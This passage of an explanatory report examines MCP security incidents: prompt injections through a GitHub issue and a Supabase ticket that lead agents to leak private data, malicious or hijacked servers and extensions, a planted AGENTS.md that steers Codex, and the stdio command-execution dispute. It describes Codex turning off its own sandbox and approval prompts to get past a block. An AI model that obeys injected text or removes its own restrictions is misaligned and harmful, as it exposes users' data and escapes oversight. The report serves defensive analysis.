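3. The GitHub server returns the issue, and its text enters the model's context.
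4. The model follows the instructions and calls the server again to read the private repositories. The server allows this because the owner's token covers them.
5. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. The request contains the private information, and anyone can read it.

The agent revealed the names of private projects, the test user's salary and a plan to move to South America. It ran in Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

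The post first calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but later explains that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a server update alone. The later description is more accurate, because the server did what the owner's agent requested, and the owner was allowed to read and publish everything involved.

An ordinary access rule would have stopped the attack at step 4. The owner asked about one public repository, so the agent needed a token for only that repository. With such a token, the model could still have followed the attacker's instructions, but the server would have denied access to the private repositories.

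Invariant Labs considers token limits too rigid for agents and proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. The rule would have stopped this attack without requiring the owner to create a new token for each task. But it would block legitimate work across several repositories, and it wouldn't protect a single repository that contains both private material and text from outsiders.

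In August 2025, GitHub (2025) updated its server to scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, to stop agents from publishing them. This addresses some of the most damaging leaks, but the scan would probably have missed the salary and the relocation plan because they are not credentials.

### How a support ticket reached a whole database

A few weeks later, the security company General Analysis described a similar attack on a database. Supabase hosts databases for application developers, and its MCP server lets a coding assistant query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the main parts of the demonstration, which involves an application with a customer support form.

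Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the access that each party had:

| Who | Access to the database |
| --- | --- |
| Customer, who may be an attacker | Can create their own tickets and messages |
| Human support worker | Can read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's AI agent | Can read and change every table |

Row-level security restricts the customer, but the agent uses a special role called `service_role`, which ignores those restrictions by design. The attacker submits a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list recent tickets, the agent reads those instructions. It then opens a private table of access tokens for other services and copies the contents into a new message on the attacker's ticket. The attacker reads the message through the ordinary support form.

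Pomerium calls the agent a confused deputy, since it uses the developer's powers for a customer who has almost none.

The application already had a suitable access rule, but it applied only to people. A human support worker could read tickets but couldn't open the token table. If the agent had used the support worker's role, the database would have blocked its request for the tokens. Some risk would remain, because that role can read and answer other customers' tickets, so an injected instruction might make the agent copy one customer's complaint into another's ticket.

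Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a reply from September, objects that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. The objection is technically correct, but row-level security didn't protect the data the agent could read, because the rules don't apply to the role it was using.

A read-only connection would have stopped the attack when the agent tried to write the tokens into the ticket, though the agent could still have read them. Supabase recommends read-only mode by default in its documentation, but in the set-up described there, the user has to turn it on by adding a setting to the server's address. The user can also turn off groups of tools that the agent doesn't need.

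Read-only mode blocks only one way of leaking the secrets. They would still be in the model's context, and the agent might send them out through another tool, such as email. Supabase warns that prompt injection remains its main concern even in this mode. Its developers had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, and experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

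### Why agents have more access than they need

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, text from people who may be hostile, and a way to send data out. Usually a user has to connect several servers before all three are present. The GitHub and Supabase servers each provide all three, so installing either one alone can make a user vulnerable.

Broad access is convenient because nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. A developer may ask it to summarise tickets and later to repair a database table, and one powerful credential covers both. Employees often have more access than they need for the same reason. But an employee will usually recognise that a customer's request to post the company's passwords is absurd, whereas a model may comply. Permissions that are tolerable for an employee can therefore be dangerous when given to an agent doing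 the same work.

Supabase most strongly recommends keeping agents away from production data (the live data of real customers) and connecting them to a test database with made-up or anonymised records. This works well for writing and testing software, but it can't help an agent that has to answer real customers or update their accounts. Supabase also concedes that many people who build applications with AI don't have a separate test database and work directly on the live one.

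The operator can give agents that need live data a separate, limited credential for each task. In the sales example, an agent that reads incoming support forms might have access only to those forms, while a different agent prepares contract renewals. This takes more work to set up, and an agent sometimes won't be able to finish a job.

Asking the user to approve each call requires less planning, but Supabase warns that users will tire of it. Supabase also advises checking that no part of the request is hidden off screen, since it can look harmless if the user sees only the first few words.

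### Why logs may not show a leak

Operators often look for attacks by searching logs for failures, such as wrong passwords and refused requests. The leaks described above may produce none. A basic log records the time, the user, the tool and whether the call succeeded, and all of this can look normal:

| Type of leak | What a basic log shows | What would reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One customer receives another's data | A logged-in user made a successful search | Which company owned the records in the reply |
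| The GitHub demonstration | The owner read some repositories and opened a pull request | That a public issue entered the context just before the agent read private files |
| The Supabase demonstration | The developer's agent read two tables and added a message | That the developer had asked only for a list of tickets |

UpGuard advises organisations to log all requests in detail, especially queries that a model has written, and Supabase recommends logging every MCP query. These logs would help investigators reconstruct either demonstration. Even a complete record of requests may not be enough for a failure like Asana's, because the request was proper and the error was in the reply. The server would also have to record which customer owned the data it returned.

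The whole sequence may not appear in any single log. The MCP server receives the calls, but usually not the conversation that led to them. The host has the conversation, but may not have information about which records are confidential or who owns them. An investigator needs a shared identifier that links the user's request to each call and reply. An operator could also use it to detect some leaks automatically, for example by raising an alert when an agent reads a private repository and then writes to a public one.

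Logs that include the full text of every reply create another copy of customers' private data, which anyone with access to the logs can read. Recording only the identifiers and owners of the returned records avoids most of this risk and is enough to detect when one customer receives another's records.

Poor logs also weaken the evidence about how often these leaks occur. The demonstration shows only that an attack can work, and Supabase wrote in September 2025 that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data through MCP. But the absence of reports is less reassuring because affected companies might not notice a leak.

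### Confirmed breaches in 2026

In November 2026, the German web-hosting company Mittwald disclosed an attack through its MCP server, which customers used to connect AI assistants to mStudio, the company's system for managing websites. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days.

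Unlike the Asana incident, this was a deliberate break-in. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, explains that the attacker used the server to read session tokens, the strings that identify logged-in users. The attacker first tested the flaw on October 21. Over the following days, they behaved like a normal customer, created test accounts and tried simple injection attacks. On October 27, they registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes.

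Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on November 4, blocked an account and shut down the MCP server. It said on November 7 that it could find no further activity by the attacker, but a second attack followed the night before November 12. The company then shut off mStudio, its customer centre and remote logins again. Cornelißen advises anyone who has used the server since October 27 to replace their keys and other credentials.

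Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI, because its logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin points out that an ordinary script could work just as quickly, and that Mittwald offered no other evidence. As of November 9, it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software it used.

Another confirmed breach that month began at an MCP server that required no login. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that an attacker entered a test environment at Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, and eventually queried a live database containing customers' names and email addresses.

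It is difficult to tell from these reports how many people were affected. Mittwald's 56 projects could include websites with thousands of registered users or none, and Asana's 1,000 customers were organisations rather than individuals. Zhou and colleagues found an open customer-relationship server holding more than 5,000 records, but this shows only that a stranger could have copied them.

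## Malicious and hijacked servers, from September 2025

The servers that leaked data in 2025 came from well-meaning developers, but in September researchers found a server whose developer had deliberately turned it against its users. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers described it as the first malicious MCP server in real use. An attacker can also hijack an honest developer's server by breaking into the platform that hosts it or the account that publishes it.

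### How servers reach their users

People get MCP servers in three main ways:

- Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, store code that the user's machine downloads and runs. Almost anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't taken.
- Directories help users find servers. They typically give a description and installation instructions, while the code itself stays in a registry or on GitHub, or runs at the operator's own address.
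- Hosting platforms run servers on behalf of their authors. The user connects over the network and installs nothing.

A local server runs with the user's permissions, so installing one gives its author those permissions without the author having to find a flaw. If the salesperson installs a new document server, its code can read saved passwords, send files to an outside address or change other programs' settings.

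The author can also change the code later by publishing an update. Configuration files often name a package without a version number, so the machine may download the newest version. A user who read the code before installing it may be running different code a month later.

A hosted server can't read files on the user's laptop, but it receives the user's requests and often the keys to other services. The user also can't choose which version of the server runs.

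Sometimes no person chooses the package. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers registered unclaimed package names that appeared in files agents might read. Any machine that ran one of the packages contacted the researchers' server. A machine at a Fortune 500 company did so within an hour, followed by a few dozen more at other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

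### How postmark-mcp copied its users' email

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their applications. It publishes its own MCP server on GitHub, which lets an agent send messages and use email templates. An unrelated developer copied this code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi Security, the company that discovered the attack, it worked like this:

1. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 did what users expected.
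2. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which put the developer's own address in the BCC (blind copy) field of every outgoing message.
3. When an agent used the server to send an email, the intended recipient got it as usual, and so did the developer.
4. The server told the agent that the message had gone out, which was true.

The email's other recipients could not see the BCC address. Asking the user to approve each call would not have helped either, because the host shows the call that the model wrote, with its recipient, subject and text, and the server added the extra address afterwards. The attack didn't involve the model, though Koi Security may be right that an assistant will copy mail to a stranger if a tool tells it to. A conventional program that used the same package to send email would have leaked the same messages.

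All the harmless versions of postmark-mcp came out within about two days. According to *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, the developer uploaded the package on September 15, 2025 and released version 1.0.16, the first malicious one, on September 17. Koi Security uses the case to show that a tool can earn trust over months of legitimate use before it turns malicious, but these dates don't support that for postmark-mcp. Users probably trusted the package mainly because it had Postmark's name and worked, and perhaps because the developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects.

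The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi Security reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of these were in active use. From this it made what it called a guess, that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package left npm. The two download figures are compatible if the package was available for little more than a week. Neither measures how many people used it, because automated systems also download new packages and one user may download the same package several times.

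The developer didn't reply when Koi Security contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Deletion prevents new installations, but copies already on users' machines continue to send mail to the same address. Users have to remove the package themselves, check their mail logs for the extra recipient, and replace any password or key they emailed while version 1.0.16 was installed.

Other tools for agents have also started out harmless and later turned malicious. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes a package that offered a user interface for Codex and later began stealing login tokens, including refresh tokens that never expire.

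### How one flaw exposed Smithery's hosted servers

Smithery is a directory that also hosts many of the servers it lists. An author puts the server's code on GitHub, and Smithery packages it and runs it. This saves authors and users a lot of work, but puts thousands of servers and their users' keys under one company's control. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian found a way to take over almost all of the hosted servers.

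The author's code comes with a settings file that tells Smithery which folder to package, along with a list of build instructions that run on Smithery's machine. The researchers used these as follows:

1. They submitted a server whose settings file named the folder above its own. Smithery's software didn't check that the folder was inside the author's project, which is a path traversal flaw.
2. That folder was the home directory of the account that packaged the servers. The software copied its contents into the build, and the researchers' instructions sent a list of the files to an outside address.
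3. One of the files held an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran Smithery's servers. The researchers retrieved it in a second build.
4. The token was there so that Smithery could store its packaged servers with Fly.io. It also turned out to control the machines themselves, and the researchers could use it to list 3,243 applications and run commands on them with full administrator rights.
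5. On one hosted server, they recorded the incoming traffic and found an API key that a client had sent for the search service Brave.

Most of the 3,243 applications were MCP servers, and the rest belonged to Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian concludes that an attacker could have repeated step 5 across the platform and collected keys from thousands of customers. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers captured traffic from only one server. An attacker could also have changed the servers' responses to plant instructions in the context of every connected model.

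The path traversal flaw alone would have done much less damage. Fly.io uses the same type of token for storing software and for controlling machines, so what a token can do depends only on the permissions of the account behind it. If Smithery had used an account that could only store software, the researchers could not have used its token to run commands on the live servers. They might still have tampered with the stored copies, which would be a serious but slower attack.

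GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13. Smithery replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw the next day, then finished the fix on June 15. GitGuardian writes that no evidence of exploitation was found, but it doesn't explain what was checked. The lack of evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who recorded traffic on a hosted server might not have left an obvious trace.

Users of these servers could not have prevented the attack by checking the code, because the code was fine. Short-lived, narrow credentials in place of permanent API keys would have limited the damage, but GitGuardian warns against relying on OAuth alone. In the 2025 attack on the sales software company Salesloft, thieves stole OAuth credentials that Salesloft stored for its customers.

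### Nine of eleven directories accepted a test server

Directories could act as a checkpoint by reviewing servers before listing them. To test whether they do, the security company OX Security submitted a harmless server, made to resemble a malicious one, to eleven directories in 2026. Nine accepted it, according to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that these nine did no review and credits only GitHub's registry with blocking the submission, which leaves one directory unaccounted for.

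The test shows that getting a server listed is easy, but it didn't measure how many people would install the server or how quickly a directory would remove one found to be harmful. OX Security published the result as part of a broader argument about how MCP starts local programs, and the company sells products that detect the problems it describes. That commercial interest probably doesn't matter much here because the result is so simple.

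OX Security advises users to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. This should keep out crude fakes, but a directory that examined postmark-mcp on its first day would have found working code. The harmful update would then have gone straight to npm without passing through the directory again. A reviewer also can't read the code of a server that offers only a web address. To catch either problem, the directory would have to keep checking servers after listing them.

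### A planted file that registers a server for every later session

An attacker may be able to get an agent to install a server instead of persuading a person to do it. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes a file the company found on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to add an MCP server of the attacker's choosing to its own settings.

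The planted file was an AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers often put a text file with this name in a project folder, with notes on how to test the code or which tools to use, and a coding agent that starts in that folder reads the file and follows it. Downloads isn't normally a project folder, but people do start agents there to sort files or work on something they have just downloaded.

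The planned sequence was:

1. The user opens Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task.
2. Codex reads AGENTS.md, which looks like a long set of ordinary engineering guidelines. A section near the end tells it to set up a "project tools" server.
3. Codex adds the server to its settings file, along with the command for starting it. This command installs a malicious npm package called function-color.
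4. From then on, every Codex session on that computer reads the same settings file and runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user has open.

Step 4 makes the attack persistent. An ordinary prompt injection ends when its text leaves the model's context, but here the model has to follow the injected instructions only once. The host then starts the server automatically, like any other server in its settings. Deleting AGENTS.md doesn't undo this, so the user has to remove the server from the settings file. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) also advises replacing the agent's login credentials. If function-color is already on the machine, Forever Security regards the whole machine as compromised.

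Forever Security's software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click, but they couldn't confirm that this happened to the customer. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that browsers treat such downloads differently. In a test by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked the user first.

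The researchers then tested the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) quotes their result that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, they replaced the package with a harmless program that opens a calculator, and they ran the real package only once. They believe the file's length and dull tone mattered, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package.

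Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own instruction file for it, which asked the agent to send its traffic through a computer they controlled instead of registering a server. Claude Code complied about half the time, which exposed the user's login token. It normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses. The two rates come from different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other.

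Forever Security also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This figure is hard to interpret because, according to the same report, half of the companies measured had employees using such agents at all. Forever Security also sells monitoring for agents, so its customers may not be typical.

### Is there anything to patch?

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Neither company appears to have responded publicly by November 2.

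The agents worked as designed, but the companies could change the design. Codex could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, require the user's approval for any change to its machine-wide settings, or, better still, prevent the agent from editing those settings. Any of these changes would have broken the sequence, and the approval step in Claude Code probably explains part of its lower rate. The changes would make agents slightly less convenient, which is a reason to hesitate, but they are still possible.

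In earlier cases, vendors have tended to accept this type of risk. NVIDIA researchers showed in April 2026 that a compromised code library could write an AGENTS.md file to steer Codex. OpenAI concluded that this was not much worse than any other compromised library, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for developers. That was a fair judgement there, since an attacker whose library is already running on the machine can do harm without an agent's help. It doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, where the attacker may have placed only a text file.

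*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security-testing company Mindgard, describes a related problem in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three store a user's approval of a folder and apply it to later changes to the folder's files, including changes by other people. Mindgard reported this in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

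A week after Forever Security's report, an attacker used an official account to distribute malware to users of the code editor Cursor. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons that run inside the editor, distributed tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) compares the accounts of the companies and researchers involved.

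The extension puts a coding agent into the editor and runs with the editor's permissions, so although it isn't an MCP server, a malicious copy can do at least as much harm. The tampered versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, appeared under Anthropic's verified account. Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off, so some people may have received the malware without doing anything. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected.

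The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. It sent the attacker details such as the user's name, email address and computer name, along with the names, but not the values, of environment variables. It also tried to give the attacker remote login access to the machine. This failed on most Windows and macOS machines because it needed administrator rights. But the attacker's login key and the code that kept retrying stayed on the machine, and updating to the clean version 2.1.314 did not remove them.

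By November 2, neither company had explained how the attacker published under Anthropic's name. An Anthropic staff member wrote that nobody had compromised the company's systems or laptops, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

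### Which defences would have worked

Advice about installing software often recommends four precautions. Users can pin the version they install so that it doesn't change without their approval. Publishers can sign a package with a secret key, which lets the user's machine confirm who made it and that nobody has altered it since. A registry or directory can verify that a publisher is the company it claims to be. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment such as a container, can limit which files and network addresses a program can reach.

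None of them would have stopped all four attacks:

| Case | Fixed version | Signature | Verified publisher | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| postmark-mcp | Only for users who already had a clean version | No | Yes, if users insisted on Postmark's own account | No |
| Smithery | No | No | No | Yes, around the build process |
| Planted AGENTS.md | No | No | Only if Codex refused other publishers | Yes, if Codex couldn't turn it off |
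| Claude Code extension | Only for users who already had a clean version | Possibly | No | Partly |

Pinning the version would have protected few users of postmark-mcp, because the clean versions were the newest for only about two days. Waiting before installing any new release would have worked better. The malicious version came out on September 17, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on September 26, so a two-week wait would have been enough. For the Claude Code extension, one day would have been enough. Waiting also delays security fixes, however, and users of mcp-remote, for example, needed its fix immediately. Operators can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but then someone has to read the announcements.

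NVIDIA recommends that users also pin the versions of the other packages that a server depends on. The harmful code isn't always in the package that the user chose. David notes that function-color was a wrapper around a second package, which downloaded the malware.

A signature only proves where a package came from, so a dishonest developer can still sign malware. Signatures are more useful against hijacking. Assuming the staff member's account is right, the tampered copies would have been rejected if Anthropic had signed its extension with a key kept on its own systems and Cursor had checked for that signature. A signature that the marketplace adds automatically to whatever an account uploads would not have helped.

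Verifying publishers would have exposed postmark-mcp, whose publisher had no connection with Postmark. But for the Claude Code extension, the verified account made the malware look more trustworthy.

Sandboxes come closest to a general solution for local servers because they don't depend on anyone recognising the malware in advance. If the salesperson's document server can open only the contracts folder and has no network access, a malicious update can damage the contracts but can't send them anywhere by itself. OX Security recommends a sandbox and advises against giving a server access to a shell or the whole disk unless its job requires it.

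However, a sandbox can't block a harmful action that looks like the server's normal work. postmark-mcp had to contact Postmark to send email, and the extra copies went out through the same connection. Restricting recipients at the mail service could have stopped the copies, but only for users who write to a known group of people.

The sandbox also has to be outside the agent's control. In Forever Security's tests, Codex's own sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed. Codex then started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts turned off. David writes that the planted file told it to do this, whereas KIberblick quotes Forever Security as saying that the model came up with the setting itself. In either case, the agent had permission to remove its own restrictions. An operator can prevent this by running the agent in a container or virtual machine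 that it cannot reconfigure, and by making the file that lists its MCP servers read-only.

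## The April 2026 dispute over commands run by local servers

To connect to a local server, a host first starts it by running the command in the host's settings. The planted file for Codex relied on this. In April 2026, OX Security argued that this behaviour is a critical flaw in MCP itself, because the official software development kits run any command they receive. Anthropic replied that local servers are supposed to work this way. The two companies largely agree about what the code does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse.

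### How a host starts a local server

A local server's entry in the settings names a program and lists its arguments, which are the options and file names the program receives when it starts. The entry for the salesperson's document server, for example, might name Python and the file containing the server's code. The host passes this entry to the development kit, and the following happens:

1. The kit asks the operating system to start the program with those arguments.
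2. The kit connects to the program's standard input and output.
3. The host sends its first MCP message and waits for a reply.
4. If the reply is valid, the host can use the server. Otherwise it reports an error.

The host can't detect whether the program is an MCP server until step 4, but the program has been running since step 1. If the entry names a program that deletes files, it may delete them before the error appears. A kit could prevent this only by checking the command before running it, and the official kits don't.

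This is harmless when the salesperson writes the entry, because someone who can edit the settings on their own laptop can already run programs there. It becomes a flaw when the command comes from someone the machine's owner has no reason to trust. Suppose the salesperson's company runs a web application for building agents, and the application has a form for adding MCP servers. The application starts those servers on the company's machine, so anyone who can submit the form can run a program there. Requiring a login reduces the number of possible attackers, but ordinary customers shouldn't be able to run programs on the company's machine either.

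The same problem can occur on a laptop when an agent adds the entry on an attacker's instructions, as Codex did with the planted file.

### Whether a shell runs the command

The command that reaches the operating system comes from the settings, before the channel between host and server exists. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the specification's page on local servers, that channel carries MCP messages to a server that is already running. Dumbris (2026), in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'*, is therefore incorrect in writing that any process able to write to the channel can inject commands.

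Most of the official SDK code runs the command without a shell. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the Python SDK keeps the program's name separate from its arguments and, on macOS and Linux, passes them directly to the operating system. The TypeScript SDK disables the shell option. In the Go SDK (The Go Authors, 2025), the developer supplies a prepared command object and the SDK starts it.

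The kits handle commands less consistently on Windows. npx, a common tool for downloading and running JavaScript packages, is a batch file on Windows and needs the Windows command shell to run. The C# kit has wrapped almost every Windows command in that shell for this reason, while the Java documentation tells users to name the shell in their settings.

Whether the command runs through a shell matters less here than it did for Bytebot's file-writing tool, where the attacker had to slip a command into a file path and avoiding the shell would have fixed the flaw. An attacker who controls a server's entry can name any program to run, including a shell. But if an application chooses the program itself and lets strangers supply only an argument, using a shell would add a further risk.

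### What OX Security found

The investigation began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter the command for a custom local server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers found that GPT Researcher ran any command, even when no server started. They first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, which provides tools for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original kit. The adapter passes the command to the kit unchanged.

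OX Security therefore argues that one design choice reproduced the same flaw across many products. The company made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and ran commands on six live services. Its technical report describes several ways in which an attacker could supply the command:

| Product | Where the command came from | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letta | A logged-in customer | The settings page offered only remote servers, but the service also accepted requests to start local ones |
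| Langflow | Anyone who could reach the installation | Visitors could get a session token without logging in and use it to add a server |
| Flowise | Someone configuring a server | The software allowed only certain programs, but one of them could run any other command |
| Windsurf | A malicious website that the agent read | The agent changed the user's settings without showing the change |

The researchers attacked Letta by altering the request that their own browser sent when testing a connection. The page's menu didn't list local servers, but Letta's service still accepted them. OX Security reports that the commands then ran on Letta's production machines.

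Flowise's developers knew about the risk, so they removed special characters from the input and restricted which programs it could name. However, the permitted programs included npx, which has an option for running a command supplied as text. Upsonic, another tool for building agents, had a similar gap.

OX Security calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. The term fits only the later steps, in which Windsurf changes its settings and runs the command without asking for approval. OX Security also lists Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but attacks on those products needed some user action.

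The company reports at least ten CVEs. Its table lists ten products that use MCP but only nine different CVE numbers, because it gives CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* gives a total of more than 14 CVEs and notes that the protocol itself has none for this behaviour.

These findings are good evidence that the mistake was common and serious, since the researchers ran commands on real services.

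### What the 150 million downloads count

OX Security also gives three much larger figures: more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These are estimates of how widely the affected software has spread, and the researchers did not test 200,000 installations.

The download figure is a poor measure of how many people were at risk. Automated builds inflate it, as they do for other MCP packages. Many developers also use a kit only to build a server, and never use the part that starts other programs. Even a host that uses this part is safe from the web-form attack if only its owner can choose the command.

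The figure of 7,000 servers is hard to interpret. An MCP server that only answers requests doesn't start local servers, so being on the internet doesn't expose it to this flaw. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers of all kinds, which is close enough to suggest that OX Security may have counted public servers in general. The company didn't explain in its announcement how it got from 7,000 to 200,000, which it gave as an upper limit ("up to").

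A better estimate would count applications that let outsiders add local servers. The closest figure from OX Security is the 915 publicly accessible Langflow installations it found through Shodan. Some operators may have changed the default settings, so the number that can be attacked without a login could be lower.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the way the kits start servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input. LangChain also called the behaviour expected.

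ITPro quotes another reason from Anthropic, that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". This makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before editing its settings, but it doesn't apply to the Langflow or Letta cases, where the attacker sent the command to a web service and nobody asked the machine's owner for permission. Windsurf didn't get meaningful permission either, because it hid the change, but that was a fault in Windsurf rather than in the kit.

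Anthropic's argument about input is stronger, because an SDK receives the command as text, with no information about whether the user, the developer or a stranger wrote it. The application usually has that information, so it is better placed to block the command.

### ARMO's comparison with other developer tools

Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security company ARMO, defended the design the following week in a blog post, *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026). He accepts that the affected products had real flaws but objects to blaming MCP, because many developer tools read a command from a file and run it. An npm package can specify a script that runs during installation, and Jupyter, a program for interactive coding, has used a very similar settings file since about 2015. Hirschberg concludes that starting a local MCP server is no more of a vulnerability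 than installing a package.

He supports this with a 2024 flaw in Git. Git runs scripts from a repository's "hooks" folder by design. The flaw let a malicious repository write its own script into that folder while a user was copying the repository. By the same reasoning, running a configured command is an MCP feature, and the flaw is letting an attacker write the configuration.

The comparison works well for software on a developer's own machine. It is less convincing for web applications, because few websites have a reason to ask visitors for a Git hook. But many MCP applications have a reason to let users add servers, since the protocol is meant for connecting to new tools, so their developers are more likely to build a form that passes user input to a function that runs commands.

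Hirschberg thinks AI agents have changed the risk. Older tools relied on a person to review a settings file before it took effect, but an agent can write the file after reading hostile text. He proposes copying direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a folder. It requires approval the first time and again whenever the file's contents change.

This would have interrupted the attacks on Windsurf and on Codex through the planted AGENTS.md, if the agent couldn't approve the change itself. It wouldn't protect a web application if the person submitting the command could also approve it.

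### What a protocol's authors owe to developers

OX Security argues that whoever writes the shared code should make it safe by default, because most developers aren't security engineers and tens of thousands of them can't be expected to discover the same danger separately. Anthropic holds that a developer who connects a public form to a function that starts programs has to check the form's input.

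The Python kit's documentation describes the command as "The executable to run to start the server." This makes clear that the function starts a program, but the description includes no warning against accepting the program's name from an untrusted user. A warning alone wouldn't have prevented every case, because Flowise's developers understood the danger and still left a gap.

OX Security traced the affected products to the same code, which is better evidence of a common cause than Mohiuddin had for repeated SSRF flaws. But OX Security doesn't report how many developers used that code safely, so it's unclear whether the design misled most developers or a small minority.

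flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists four changes that OX Security proposed. They would have had different costs:

| Proposed change | What it could prevent | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run only commands declared in a manifest, a file describing the server | Users entering arbitrary commands in a form | Private servers would need manifests, and an attacker might be able to supply one |
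| Block high-risk programs by default | Direct use of those programs | Many servers start through general tools such as npx, which can run almost anything |
| Make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" for commands that can vary | Developers exposing the function without realising the risk | A developer can turn it on and still not check the input |
| Require directories to list only servers with manifests signed by verified developers | Anonymous publishers listing malicious servers | It doesn't affect commands entered directly into an application |

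Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal suggests the problem would be difficult to fix without breaking functionality. This is only an inference. Dumbris argues that replacing stdio would break existing servers. That is probably true, but OX Security's proposals would keep stdio and restrict how applications use it.

A strict list of permitted programs would block some legitimate servers. The salesperson's company, for example, might write its own document server and give the program a name that isn't on the list. The list would need an exception for such programs, and an application could expose that exception to strangers. llmist's *MCP Security* describes a library for AI applications that uses a permitted list by default and allows an override for trusted commands. This shows that the approach can work for at least one library, but not how much existing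 software would fail if the official kits adopted it.

The "dangerous mode" would probably have caused the least disruption. Because a kit can't detect where a command came from, it would have had to require the setting for every command, including ordinary ones in desktop applications. Existing applications would have needed a small change, and the maintainers could have warned developers for several months before enforcing it. The setting would have made developers confront the risk before releasing an unsafe form, though it wouldn't have made the form safe.

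Anthropic is right that the web application's developer is responsible for a public form that runs commands. But the protocol's designers should still add a safeguard that is easy to implement once they know that many developers make the same mistake. Padilla argues for requiring logins by default on similar grounds.

Developers can reduce the risk without changes to the kits. OX Security advises them either to keep user input out of local server commands or to let users choose from a fixed list of commands. Each command's arguments should be fixed too, or the application may have the same flaw as Flowise. A service that needs only remote servers should reject every request to start a local one, even if its settings page doesn't offer that option. A sandbox can limit the damage if one of these checks fails.

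### What has changed since April 2026

Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but left responsibility with developers. Saleme reports in *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior* that OX Security concluded the update fixed nothing. The policy change did not alter how the kits run commands, though it may help developers who read it.

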